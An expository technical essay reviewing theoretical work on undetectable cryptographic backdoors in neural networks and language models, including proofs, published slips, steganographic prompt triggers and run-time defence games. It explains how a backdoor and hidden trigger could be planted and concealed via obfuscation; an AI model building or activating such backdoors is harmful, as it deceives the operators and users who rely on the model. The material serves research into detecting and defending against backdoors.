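The attacker works on the circuit, after the first conversion and before obfuscation. They divide the binary digits of the input into three parts: the high-order digits x_C, which carry the substance of the loan application, and two blocks of low-order digits, x_PRG and x_S. They pick a random seed s\* for a pseudorandom generator PRG, and generate a signing key sk with its public verification key pk. They also choose a hidden function Ĉ, which for a loan model can simply be the constant answer "approve". The backdoored circuit is

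C̃(x) = Ĉ(x_C) if PRG(x_PRG) = PRG(s\*) and Verify(pk, x_C, x_S) = 1, and C(x) otherwise.

The condition in the middle is the verifier, which the attacker installs by editing the circuit directly. The attacker needs only the finished network, so a firm that a bank hired only to obfuscate someone else's honestly trained model could also plant the backdoor. For language models, the hidden function is a second model, and the trigger has to be hidden in the wording of the input text.

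To get an application approved, the consultancy signs the high-order digits with sk, then writes the seed and the signature into the low-order digits. Suppose an application has 40 numerical fields with 36 binary digits each, and the first 20 digits of each field count as high-order. That leaves 40 × 16 = 640 low-order digits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. Rewriting them changes each field by less than 2⁻²⁰ of its range, which is less than a dollar for a salary field that runs from zero to a million dollars.

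The generator check makes the backdoor undetectable, as the proof below shows. On its own, it would leave the backdoor replicable because every trigger contains the same seed. The signature check prevents replication, as it did in the 2022 construction.

The formal version of this claim has a small loophole because the signature doesn't cover the low-order digits. If some of those digits are unused, or if the generator ignores part of its seed, a customer can change them and get what technically counts as a new trigger. That trigger would only get the same application approved again, and signing the low-order digits too would close the loophole.

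### Noise on the input

As with the signature backdoor, the bank can disturb the low-order digits of every application before passing it to the model. It could add a little random noise or round the salary to the nearest ten dollars. This would lose very little accuracy because the honest model is smooth, which also keeps the conversion error low. If the honest model has L = 100, moving every field by 2⁻²⁰ of its range changes the output by at most about 0.0001.

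Kalavasis and colleagues raise the defence themselves and agree that it would stop the attack as described. They reply that the history of cryptographic backdoors is a long series of attacks, fixes and new attacks that get past the fixes. They say modified versions of their attack could also get past this defence, but they don't construct one. They see their main contribution as showing that such vulnerabilities exist.

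That seems fair as a description of the theorem, which is about detection and doesn't depend on what the bank does to its inputs, but it is less convincing as a reason for the bank to worry. To survive the noise, a trigger would have to use the digits that carry information about the applicant, which the bank can't disturb without losing that information. The changes to the application would then be larger and harder to pass off as innocuous. As with smoothing in the previous section, the bank would still have to guess how large a trigger the attacker might use.

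### Why the generator can't be a logic puzzle

The proof that the backdoor is hidden requires a way to randomly draw puzzles that have a solution and puzzles that don't, so that no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds. Nobody knows how to get this from the worst-case hardness of satisfiability (SAT) puzzles alone, which is why, as the first section explained, that hardness isn't enough to hide a backdoor.

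A pseudorandom generator (PRG) can supply the puzzle, which is to find a seed s such that PRG(s) = r for a given string r. A solution exists if the generator produced r, but almost certainly doesn't if r is truly random. No efficient test can tell these cases apart, because it would have to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. Whether r has a seed can also be written as a SAT formula. In that sense the construction does hide a SAT puzzle in the model, but it draws the puzzle from a source that cryptographers have good reason to think is hard on average.

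The generator doubles the length of its seed so that a random string almost certainly has no seed. With 128-bit seeds, a random 256-bit string has a seed with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If the generator added only one bit, up to half of all random strings could have a seed. An arbitrary one-way function would not be enough, because some one-way functions can output every string of the right length, and then every puzzle would have a solution.

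### The proof, step by step

For any 256-bit string r, let C_r be the circuit that outputs Ĉ(x_C) if PRG(x_PRG) = r and the signature verifies, and C(x) otherwise. The backdoored circuit is C_r with r = PRG(s\*). The proof gets from the backdoored model to the clean one by way of a third circuit, which nobody ever releases:

1. the obfuscation of C_r, where r = PRG(s\*) (the backdoored model);
2. the obfuscation of C_r, where r is a random 256-bit string;
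3. the obfuscation of C (the clean model).

If some efficient test could distinguish circuit 1 from circuit 2, anyone could use it to break the generator. Given a string r that might be pseudorandom or random, they would generate the signature keys themselves, build C_r, obfuscate it and run the test. They wouldn't need the seed, because C_r contains only r. These steps take polynomial time, so no such test can exist if the generator is secure.

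Except with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, no seed produces the random string r, so no input can pass the generator check. The hidden branch then never runs, and C_r gives the same answer as C on every input. If circuits 2 and 3 also have the same size, iO guarantees that no efficient test can tell their obfuscations apart.

Adding up the steps, a test's advantage in telling the backdoored circuit from the clean one is at most

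(advantage against the generator) + 2⁻¹²⁸ + (advantage against iO),

which is negligible. The same holds after the conversion back into a network, because that conversion is a public procedure with no secrets. Anyone with a test for networks could convert a circuit first and then apply the test.

The proof avoids the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues saw by first using the generator to replace the backdoored circuit with one that looks the same but has no working backdoor. It then applies iO only to that circuit and the clean one, which compute the same function. It couldn't apply iO directly to the clean and backdoored circuits, because they compute different functions. The argument doesn't use signatures, so a backdoor with only the generator check would be equally undetectable.

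### Checking the published proof

The appendix in which Kalavasis and colleagues prove this result uses the same argument but contains several slips. The most confusing is in the definition of the intermediate circuits, which compares PRG(x_PRG) with PRG(r) instead of with r. PRG(r) is undefined, because r is twice as long as the generator's input. If r were shortened to fit, r itself would open the hidden branch, so the branch would never be dead. The appendix also writes 2^λ in two places where it needs 2^(−λ), and the theorem's bound contains an undefined parameter λ₃ that should evidently be λ. Finally, the ordinary branch reads the whole input in the appendix, as in the formula above, but only the high-order digits in the main text. The main text's version would work only if the clean circuit also ignored the low-order digits.

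None of these slips affects the conclusion, but the proof also omits a padding step that matters more in practice. iO guarantees indistinguishability only for circuits of equal size, and C̃ is larger than C because it contains a generator, a signature check and the hidden function. Honest vendors must therefore pad C to the size of C̃ with useless gates before obfuscating it. Otherwise, a bank that knew the vendor's architecture could work out how large the obfuscated network should be and notice that the backdoored one was too big. When the hidden function is a constant, the padding only has to match the size of the two checks.

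The proof that triggers still work after the circuit is converted into a network also has a gap as written. The conversion's error bound requires the circuit's output to change very little between neighbouring inputs. The proof assumes that the backdoored circuit meets this requirement, but the circuit fails it near a trigger, where changing a single digit of the signature can turn an approval back into a rejection.

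The triggers still work, for a reason the proof doesn't give. *Activate* sets every field to an exact multiple of 1/2^k. Each of the 2n + 1 copies shifts the fields up by at most half of 1/2^k, so every copy has the same first k digits as the trigger. The network might get the wrong digits from the unshifted copy, which lies on the edge of a strip, but it gets the right digits from the other 2n, so the median is the hidden function's answer.

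### Which key is in the network?

Kalavasis and colleagues also say that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, because anyone who inspected an unobfuscated network "would be able to see the secret key" of the signature scheme. Their formula contradicts this. The circuit only verifies signatures, which takes just the public key pk, so the signing key sk doesn't appear in it. The seed s\* doesn't appear either, because the circuit stores only PRG(s\*).

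A bank that received the network without obfuscation would see a generator check and a signature check, and would know that the model had a backdoor. It still couldn't make a trigger, because it would have to find a seed for the stored string, which would break the generator, and also forge a signature. A customer who had bought a trigger would know the seed but would still have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor on a different application. The unobfuscated network therefore resembles the signature backdoor of 2022, which is plain to see but can't be activated without the key.

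It follows that the obfuscated version is also non-replicable. Anyone who can read a circuit can obfuscate it, so if someone could make new triggers from the obfuscated network, someone holding the unobfuscated one could obfuscate it and do the same. Obfuscation therefore cannot make forgery easier, and the theorem needs it only for undetectability. The remark would be correct for a different design, in which the circuit contained a secret key and checked a message by recomputing its tag.

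### How far obfuscation is from practical use

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Under their theorem, the attacker's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit and the other parameters, but a polynomial can be enormous. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that an early line of constructions turned a formula of size s into a program of size about s^10.92, and that later improvements reduced this to about s⁵. For a formula with a million gates, which is tiny by the standards of neural networks, s⁵ is 10³⁰.

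In theory, iO needs far fewer resources now than it did then. One obstacle was that general security proofs lose a factor that grows exponentially with the number of input bits, which forces the designer to use much larger parameters. Jain and Jin showed how to avoid this loss when there is a short logical proof that the two circuits compute the same function. Ma, Dai and Shi then reduced the resources needed for such circuits to slightly more than proportional to the size of the circuit and the proof.

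The backdoor may not be able to take advantage of this. C and C_r have to look alike, and a proof that they agree must show that none of the 2¹²⁸ seeds produces r. Some generators may allow a short proof of that, but the definition of a pseudorandom generator doesn't guarantee one. An attacker who wanted both the efficiency and the theorem would have to choose a generator that allows a short proof.

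Running the obfuscated program adds further computation. Many recent schemes build iO out of functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, explain that these schemes make a nested call to the encryption algorithm for each bit of the input. They replace the nested calls with matrix multiplications. Even so, they state at the start of their abstract that iO "remains far from practical".

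An early implementation of program obfuscation shows how far the technique was from hiding a neural network. It could obfuscate nothing more complex than a 16-bit point function, a program that accepts one secret input and rejects the other 65,535. A program that small doesn't need cryptography, because publishing a table of its output for every input hides everything about how the original program worked. With 64 input bits, the table would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is impractical to publish, so obfuscation becomes useful.

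The project behind Diamond iO aims to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits. Its roadmap for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled this for the third quarter of the year and described it as the first practical iO beyond the scale of lookup tables. The loan application in the example above has 1,440 input bits, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, about the smallest that anyone uses to test classifiers, has 6,272. A network that handles either would also need far more gates than a point function. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) studies how much overhead is unavoidable.

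The assumptions behind iO are less of a problem than its running times, at least against classical computers. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two further constructions, published after the one by Jain, Lin and Sahai, to support the view that iO exists under well-founded assumptions. There is less evidence for security against quantum computers. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attacks. One of them, from 2025, relies on a new problem called Equivocal LWE and on NTRU, an older problem on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 also concerns structured lattices, so that candidate is worth re-examining.

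The faster schemes have a similar weakness, since they rely on problems that few people have tried to solve. PSE's design relies partly on newer variants of LWE, and its roadmap includes a collaboration with academics to try to break the design's assumptions. An attacker in 2026 would thus have to choose between very slow schemes with better-tested assumptions and less-tested schemes that might become usable.

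Kalavasis and colleagues suggest two ways to bring the construction closer to practice. One is to look for a cryptographic tool weaker than iO that would still hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights. The other is to replace iO with heuristic obfuscation, such as the tools software companies already use to make code hard to read. An attacker could try the second option today, but the last step of the proof would no longer hold, because nothing would guarantee that the obfuscations of C and C_r look alike. Whether anyone could find the backdoor would again depend on the skill of the people looking for it.

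## Extending the construction to language models

The backdoor in the loan classifier relies on the low-order digits of numbers, which an attacker can overwrite without anyone noticing. Text has no such digits. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swapping one token for another usually changes what a reader sees. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that there is some way to hide a string of bits in the wording of a prompt. The rest of the construction needs few changes, but the result is weaker than the one for classifiers.

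Suppose the bank replaces its application form with an assistant that reads loan requests in plain English. The consultancy that supplies the assistant wants it to behave normally except with customers who have paid for special treatment. Those customers' requests must contain a secret and still read like loan requests.

### Hiding bits in a prompt

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous. Encryption conceals what a message says, whereas steganography conceals that there is a message at all, as Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. Kalavasis and colleagues define a steganographic function as a pair of functions, σ and σ⁻¹. The first takes a prompt x of k tokens and a secret string m of M bits, and returns an altered prompt x′, also of k tokens. The second recovers the secret from the altered prompt:

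σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every prompt x and every string m.

The paper leaves building such a function out of scope but sketches a toy example. It uses a list of words that each have a common misspelling. The correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1, so "receive" would be a 0 and "recieve" a 1. Each word carries one bit, so a 128-bit seed needs a prompt with 128 of them.

The seed is random, so about half of its bits are 1s, and the customer would have to misspell about 64 words. If every second word in the prompt had a usable misspelling, the prompt would be 256 words long and a quarter of its words would be wrong. Casual observers would certainly see the errors, even if, as Kalavasis and colleagues write, they would not detect the hidden information. A 20-bit seed would take only about ten misspellings, but the bank could try all of the million or so possible seeds.

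More serious schemes for altering an existing text also have low capacity. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) gives two bits per sentence as an example of what older schemes achieved. At that rate, the seed would take up 64 sentences. The paper gives a range of one to five bits per word for schemes in which a language model writes the text from scratch, so the seed would take up between 26 and 128 words. But σ has to hide the seed in a prompt that the customer has already written.

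### What the definition leaves out

The formula above requires only that the bits can be recovered, not that x′ resemble x or look like ordinary text. A function σ that discards the prompt and writes the secret as 128 words, each "yes" or "no", satisfies the definition as long as the model accepts prompts of that length. A steganographic function therefore exists in the literal sense, but this one would be useless to the consultancy because it loses the loan request and its output would look suspicious to the bank.

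Kalavasis and colleagues clearly intend a stronger requirement than the definition states, since they describe signals that don't alter the apparent meaning of the text. Adding that requirement would make the definition too strict, because it applies to every prompt, and some prompts have no room for a secret. For example, a short sentence that already fills the model's window doesn't have 2¹²⁸ variants with the same meaning. A workable definition would have to exclude such prompts.

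Cryptographers usually require steganography to meet two conditions. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), for example, *correctness* means that the receiver can decode the message, and *security* means that no efficient observer can tell a text with a hidden message from an ordinary text produced by the same language model. The definition used for the backdoor includes only correctness.

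Adding the second would not be easy. According to Yan and colleagues, the methods with proven security use a model to generate new text rather than modify an existing text. Those methods also typically require the receiver to have the same language model as the sender. Here the receiver is the backdoored assistant, so the circuit that checks for the trigger would have to include a copy of the sender's model.

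### An honest model, a hidden model and a condition

Kalavasis and colleagues treat a language model as a function f that takes a window of k tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. They call a model f̃ a backdoored version of f if there are a second language model f̂, a steganographic function and a condition E such that:

- f̃(t) ≈ f(t) for every prompt t where E(σ⁻¹(t)) = 0;
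- f̃(t) ≈ f̂(t) for every prompt t where E(σ⁻¹(t)) = 1.

Here f is the honest model and f̂ is the hidden one. The assistant decodes every prompt, including those with nothing hidden in them, and the model that answers depends on whether the decoded bits satisfy the condition. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a student using such a backdoor to alter academic records, or someone using it to manipulate the ticket prices an airline's chatbot offers.

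The definition describes how a backdoored model is put together and nothing more. It doesn't require the backdoor to be hard to find, or even the two models to differ. If f̂ is the same as f, then every language model counts as a backdoored version of itself. All the security comes from the particular condition in the construction, which is the pseudorandom-generator check from the classifier. The consultancy picks a random seed s\* and builds

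f̃(t) = f̂(t) if PRG(σ⁻¹(t)) = PRG(s\*), and f(t) otherwise.

It then obfuscates the result. To trigger the backdoor, it gives the customer the altered prompt σ(t, s\*).

An honest customer will practically never trigger the backdoor by accident. The consultancy draws the seed at random, independently of what customers write, so common strings are no more likely to match it than rare ones. This holds even for the toy code, where most prompts decode to strings that are nearly all zeros because most people spell most words correctly.

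### The theorem

Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem for language models assumes that one-way functions, iO and a steganographic function all exist. Given any trained language model f and any hidden model f̂, an attacker can then build a backdoored model with three properties:

1. Building it takes time polynomial in the sizes of the two models' circuits, the size of the vocabulary and the security parameters.
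2. No efficient test, even with the full description of the model, can distinguish it from an honestly obfuscated version of f.
3. On the altered prompt t′ = σ(t, s\*), it gives exactly the same output as the hidden model f̂ does on t′.

The second property follows from the same argument as for classifiers, in which a random string replaces PRG(s\*) and the hidden branch becomes dead code. The argument works however σ⁻¹ decodes the prompt, because no decoded string can then pass the check. Undetectability therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the steganography. Even with the crude "yes" and "no" code, the bank couldn't find the backdoor by studying the model, although it might well notice the backdoor from the text of its customers' letters.

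The third property is cleaner than its counterpart for classifiers, where the triggered output is only close to the attacker's target, because tokens are discrete to begin with. Kalavasis and colleagues represent each one as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, which a circuit can read directly. (The output probabilities still need rounding when the models first become circuits.)

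The statement has some gaps. The definition of a steganographic function doesn't require σ⁻¹ to be efficient, and the running-time bound leaves out the size of σ⁻¹, although the attacker has to build it into the circuit. A slow σ⁻¹ would break the first property.

A less obvious gap is that the theorem covers only the first token of the answer. A language model writes one token at a time and adds each to the window before computing the next. The theorem guarantees the hidden model's output on σ(t, s\*), which is the window for the first token. For the second token, the window also contains the first, and the definition doesn't ensure that σ⁻¹ still recovers the seed. If it doesn't, the honest model takes over after a single token. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the construction as if the model output a distribution over whole sequences, which would avoid the problem but contradicts their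 definition of a language model. The simplest fix is to require that σ⁻¹ ignore whatever comes after the customer's prompt.

The definition also assumes that the model receives the same tokens that σ produces. In practice, a customer types characters, and the model's software splits them into tokens again, perhaps differently. Yan and colleagues list this mismatch among the open problems of steganography with language models. It matters here because one wrong bit in 128 is enough to prevent the backdoor from activating.

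### Why the signature is gone

Kalavasis and colleagues leave the signature check out of the language-model version and make no claim that the backdoor is non-replicable.

Their reason is that a signature must be computed on a fixed message. In a loan form, the signature goes into digits that it doesn't cover, but a prompt has no such separate part. The entire prompt is the message, and the hidden bits are a property of that same prompt, so writing a signature into the text would change the message and invalidate the signature.

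One could try signing a version of the prompt that σ does not change. For the toy code, this could be the text with its spelling corrected. But the general definition doesn't guarantee that such a version exists. A 512-bit signature would also raise the number of words needed from 128 to 640.

It isn't clear what non-replicability should mean for text. With numerical inputs, a new trigger is a new point within a fixed distance of some ordinary application, but Kalavasis and colleagues don't define a distance between prompts. A customer who changes one comma in a prompt they bought has a different prompt that may still trigger the backdoor, and whether this counts as making a new trigger is a matter of convention. Kalavasis and colleagues leave the question to future work.

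In practice, the consultancy can sell its secret only once, because the steganographic function has no key of its own. A customer who knows how the code works can read the seed from their altered prompt and hide it in any other prompt. With the toy code, a customer could probably work out the scheme by comparing the prompt before and after the alteration.

Until the first sale, the backdoor is unelicitable. Anyone who found a triggering prompt from the obfuscated model alone could decode it into a working seed and so break the generator.

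### Correcting the spelling

As a defence, Kalavasis and colleagues themselves suggest having another language model correct typos in the prompt before the assistant reads it. This would break the toy code even if the corrector missed most typos, because fixing any one of the 64 or so deliberate errors disables the trigger. A corrector that caught each error independently with a probability of only 5% would stop about 96% of triggered prompts.

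The bank loses little by using this fix, as with adding noise to a loan application. The fix would make a proofreading assistant worse, but it shouldn't harm one that handles loan requests. Kalavasis and colleagues reply, as they do for classifiers, that a modified attack could get past the fix.

However, this defence only works against codes based on spelling. Yan and colleagues' survey also covers codes based on synonym choice or sentence structure, which a spelling corrector would leave intact. To disrupt those, the bank would have to paraphrase each request, which is more likely to change the customer's meaning. The protection from rewriting therefore depends on the attacker's steganographic function, which the theorem doesn't specify.

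### An obfuscated circuit in the form of a network

This construction produces an obfuscated circuit rewritten as a neural network, not a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) with ordinary trained weights. As with classifiers, the theorem compares this model only with honestly obfuscated models, so it gives no reason to think that a backdoor could be hidden in the weights of a model trained and released in the usual way.

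The padding that iO requires for honest models is modest for the loan classifier, but here it has to match the combined size of the decoder and an entire second language model. Unless the two language models share most of their gates, every honest vendor would have to ship a model about twice the size of the one it trained.

The inputs are also large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, Kalavasis and colleagues' representation takes 50 million input bits. Numbering the tokens in binary would reduce this to 16,000 bits, still about eleven times as many as the 40-field loan form takes. The assistant would also have to run the whole obfuscated circuit once for each token of its answer.

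Nobody has built any of this. In their published paper's checklist, Kalavasis and colleagues answer the questions about experiments and code with "Theoretical work". *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the Kalavasis construction as primarily theoretical, with no practical demonstration on real-world architectures. Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked directly with transformers. Eggen and colleagues report that Draguns's team placed cryptographic functions in the weights and obtained backdoors that resist elicitation but are not fully white-box undetectable.

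## Obfuscation and the limits of catching a trigger at run time

Instead of judging a model before using it, the bank could accept that the model may have a backdoor and check each loan application as it arrives. This seems easier, because a bank that is checking the right application already has the trigger and only needs to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues found that whether a defender can do this depends on the kind of function the model computes. For simple kinds, a defender can catch nearly every trigger. If the function can be any circuit, an attacker with a good enough obfuscator can leave the defender unable to do better than guess whether an input is a trigger.

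### The rules of the game

The game has an attacker and a defender, who both know a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who also knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*, also from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\* and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
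4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs from D. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In the bank example, a random member of the public brings the consultancy a completed application, and the consultancy edits the model so that this one application gets a different answer. The application has no password or signature in its low-order digits and looks like any other, so the bank can learn nothing from it alone and has to study how the model handles it.

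The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that differ only on that input and toss a coin to decide which one to call the original. An attacker who merely saw the trigger x\* before step 1 could also defeat the defender. Suppose F contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could let f be the function that returns 1 on x\*, and let f\* be one that returns 1 on some other random input. This removes the unusual output at x\* instead of adding one. The defender can then only guess, because in either case it receives a function that returns 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated input on which the function returns 0.

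### Why rarer backdoors are easier to catch

If computing power is unlimited, the defender's chance of success depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and it equals the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can approve or reject any single income, but no such rule approves a lower income and rejects a higher one.

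Christiano and colleagues prove that the best method for catching a trigger fails with probability of order d × ε, or one half if that is smaller, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. For example, if d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, d × ε is one in a thousand, and the constants in their proof put the failure rate between about 0.05% and 1.5%.

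The method that achieves the upper figure uses retraining and voting, and is adapted from work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned data. The defender uses the function it received to label 200,000 random inputs, then predicts the output on the suspicious input from those labels alone. A classical prediction algorithm does this with an error rate of at most d/m, where m is one more than the number of labels, so about 0.5% here. If the function has a backdoor, there is up to a 20% chance that the sample includes an input on which f and f\* disagree, which could make the prediction wrong. The defender therefore repeats this a few thousand times with new samples and takes a majority vote. The vote nearly always matches f's output on the suspicious input, so the defender raises the alarm if the output of the function it received is different.

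An example with 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way shows why no method can do much better. The attacker gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. It labels the 999 by coin flips, and if the trigger is among them, it reverses that one label. The labels are equally random with or without the reversal, so the defender can only guess whether one was reversed. The trigger is among the 999 about 0.1% of the time, and half of the defender's guesses in those cases are wrong.

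A smaller ε helps the defender because it limits the attacker to changing the function's output on a smaller fraction of inputs. A function that behaves normally on all but one input in a trillion is unusual in a simple class, and retraining almost never reproduces the abnormal behavior. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the four researchers' organization, the Alignment Research Center, gives the number of parameters as a rough guide to a neural network's VC dimension. For a network with a billion parameters, the theorem therefore guarantees success only against backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion.

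The paper's appendix describes a method that needs no retraining. The defender draws one random function from the class, strongly favouring those close to the function it received, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The failure rate is higher by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think such methods are more promising against real backdoors, because a defender could approximate the draw by slightly perturbing a network's weights.

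### What can be learned can be defended

The classical prediction algorithm takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence, provided ε is smaller than 1 divided by some polynomial in n and 1/δ. They need the condition on ε because even a defender with unlimited computing power fails when ε is too large.

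Every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learning algorithm in place of the slow one. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in it and, with high probability, produce a rule that is right on nearly all inputs, whatever distribution the examples come from. The defender labels its own examples by running the function it received, learns a rule from them, repeats this several times and takes a vote among the learned rules.

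(The published proof has a small slip. It has the defender draw about 1/(5ε) examples, as in the unlimited case, which would take exponential time if ε were 2⁻ⁿ. Drawing only as many as the learning algorithm needs fixes this.)

PAC learning is a demanding standard because the algorithm must be able to make its error as small as the defender likes. Suppose the bank can train copies of its loan model that agree with the original on 97% of applications. If the copies all tend to disagree with the original on the same applications, voting won't help, and the bank will flag about 3% of its honest customers.

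The result also implies that a class nobody can defend must be one that no efficient algorithm can learn. Cryptography provides many classes that are this hard to learn.

### Functions with one value missing

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key K and an input x and returns a value F(K, x), here a single bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries the function can tell it from a table of coin flips.

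In a *puncturable* pseudorandom function, the holder of K can also make a punctured key for any input x\*. This key gives the right value on every other input, but even someone who has it and knows x\* can't efficiently distinguish F(K, x\*) from a random bit.

The standard example is a tree built from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. The key K is the root seed. The generator expands it into two new seeds, a left one for inputs beginning with 0 and a right one for inputs beginning with 1. It then expands each of those into two according to the next bit, and so on, until each input has its own seed, whose first bit is the function's value. To puncture a function on three-bit inputs at 010, the key holder gives out the seeds for 1, 00 and 011. Anyone can use these seeds to compute the function on the other seven inputs, but none of the seeds leads to 010. Puncturing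 a function on n-bit inputs at one point requires only n seeds, and the construction works if one-way functions exist.

Boneh, Kim and Montgomery point out in *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions* that an ordinary punctured key like this one completely reveals where the puncture is. Anyone holding the three seeds above can see that they don't cover 010. An attacker who wants to put a backdoor at that input has to hide the puncture. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which makes equal-sized circuits for the same function indistinguishable, is used for this.

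### The proof that circuits are not defendable

The attacker takes D to be uniform over all n-bit strings. For the original function f, it picks a random key K and obfuscates a circuit that computes F(K, x). When it learns the trigger x\*, it builds a circuit that

- uses the punctured key to compute F(K, x) on every input except x\*, and
- returns a stored bit, 1 − F(K, x\*), on x\*.

f\* is the obfuscation of this circuit. It gives the wrong answer on x\* and the right answer everywhere else, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest value possible under a uniform distribution.

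The proof uses an intermediate function g, which is the obfuscation of the same circuit with the correct bit F(K, x\*) stored instead of the reversed one. It goes from the honest case to the backdoored one in three steps:

1. (f, x) to (f, x\*). Here x is a new random input. The attacker chose f before the random draw of x\*, so x and x\* have exactly the same relation to f, and nothing changes.
2. (f, x\*) to (g, x\*). The circuits behind f and g compute the same function. If the attacker pads them to the same size, iO guarantees that no efficient test can tell their obfuscations apart. Knowing x\* doesn't help the defender, because the guarantee holds even against someone who knows both circuits.
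3. (g, x\*) to (f\*, x\*). Only the stored bit changes. Given the punctured key and x\*, the correct bit looks like a coin flip, so an efficient test can't tell whether the circuit contains the correct bit or its opposite.

For the last step, suppose an efficient test could tell g from f\* with advantage a. An attacker on the pseudorandom function would receive the punctured key, x\* and a bit that is either F(K, x\*) or a coin flip. They would store the bit in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and run the test on the result. Storing F(K, x\*) produces g, while storing a coin flip produces g or f\* with equal probability. The attacker would therefore distinguish F(K, x\*) from a coin flip with advantage a/2, which has to be negligible because the function is pseudorandom.

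If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, because a polynomial-time defender wins with probability at most negligibly above 1/2.

The intermediate circuit computes the honest function because the special case, which the trigger does reach, gives the right answer. In the proof by Kalavasis and colleagues, the intermediate circuit also computes the honest function, but because no input can reach the hidden branch.

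### How much does this tell the bank?

A defender with unlimited computing power would easily beat this attack. The defender has all the information it needs, and only the computation required to extract it protects the attacker. The VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions, so for circuits that take a million bits to describe and have 128-bit inputs, the retraining method fails with probability at most 15 × 10⁶ × 2⁻¹²⁸, which is less than one in 10³¹. Against this attacker, the defender could try every possible key until it found one whose function matched the given function on a large random sample, then compare the two functions on the suspicious input.

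The theorem also covers neural networks, since a network of moderate size can compute anything a circuit of moderate size can. But it is a worst-case result. The honest function in the proof gives answers that look like random coin flips, so it would be unsuitable for deciding loans. Adding noise to the input defeats the obfuscated loan backdoor but doesn't help here, because changing any bit of the input gives an unrelated answer. A model with a smooth, learnable relationship between applications and decisions leaves the attacker much less room.

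Some triggers may still evade an efficient defender. A lender's model might decide clear cases on their merits and settle borderline ones with a pseudorandom bit, so that applicants can't game the cutoff. If the consultancy obfuscates this model, the proof applies to any trigger that is a borderline application. If 2% of applications are borderline, an efficient defender would lose the game at least about 1% of the time.

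The result also relies on iO, and it is uncertain whether iO can resist quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of quantum-resistant iO the main open question in the area, and say that many of the assumptions behind the lattice-based candidates are known to be false. They investigate whether LWE is enough to build iO for all programs from an obfuscator that handles only pseudorandom functions, which are roughly the kind of function this proof needs to obfuscate.

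In a footnote, ARC suggests that the attacker might not need iO, and that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key hides the location of the puncture, might suffice. The attacker could release a key punctured at a random input as the honest function, and one punctured at x\* as the backdoored function. At the puncture, the released key gives an answer unrelated to the original function's. That answer is wrong about half the time, so the attacker could repeat the puncturing at x\* until the answer there was wrong. Boneh and colleagues built such functions from LWE and a related lattice problem. If the suggestion works, run-time detection would be hard for circuits under much more standard assumptions than iO requires.

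### Decision trees, where the trigger shows

A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. For trees with a modest number of leaves and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender counts how many different bits the tree reads on the suspicious input and flags the input if the count is too high.

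For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a target failure rate of 1%, the rule flags an input if the tree reads 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 17 or more with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷. Since there are at most 1,000 such leaves, the rule flags less than 1% of random inputs to an honest tree.

A backdoored tree that disagrees with the honest tree on x\* also disagrees with it on every input that matches x\* on all the bits either tree reads, because those inputs reach the same two leaves. If the honest tree reads a bits on x\* and the backdoored tree reads b, these inputs make up at least 2^(−(a + b)) of all inputs. The theorem requires ε to be below δ²/s², where s is the maximum number of leaves. Here that bound is one in ten billion, so a + b must be at least 34. The honest tree almost always reads 16 bits or fewer. In that case the backdoored tree must read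 at least 18, and the defender catches it.

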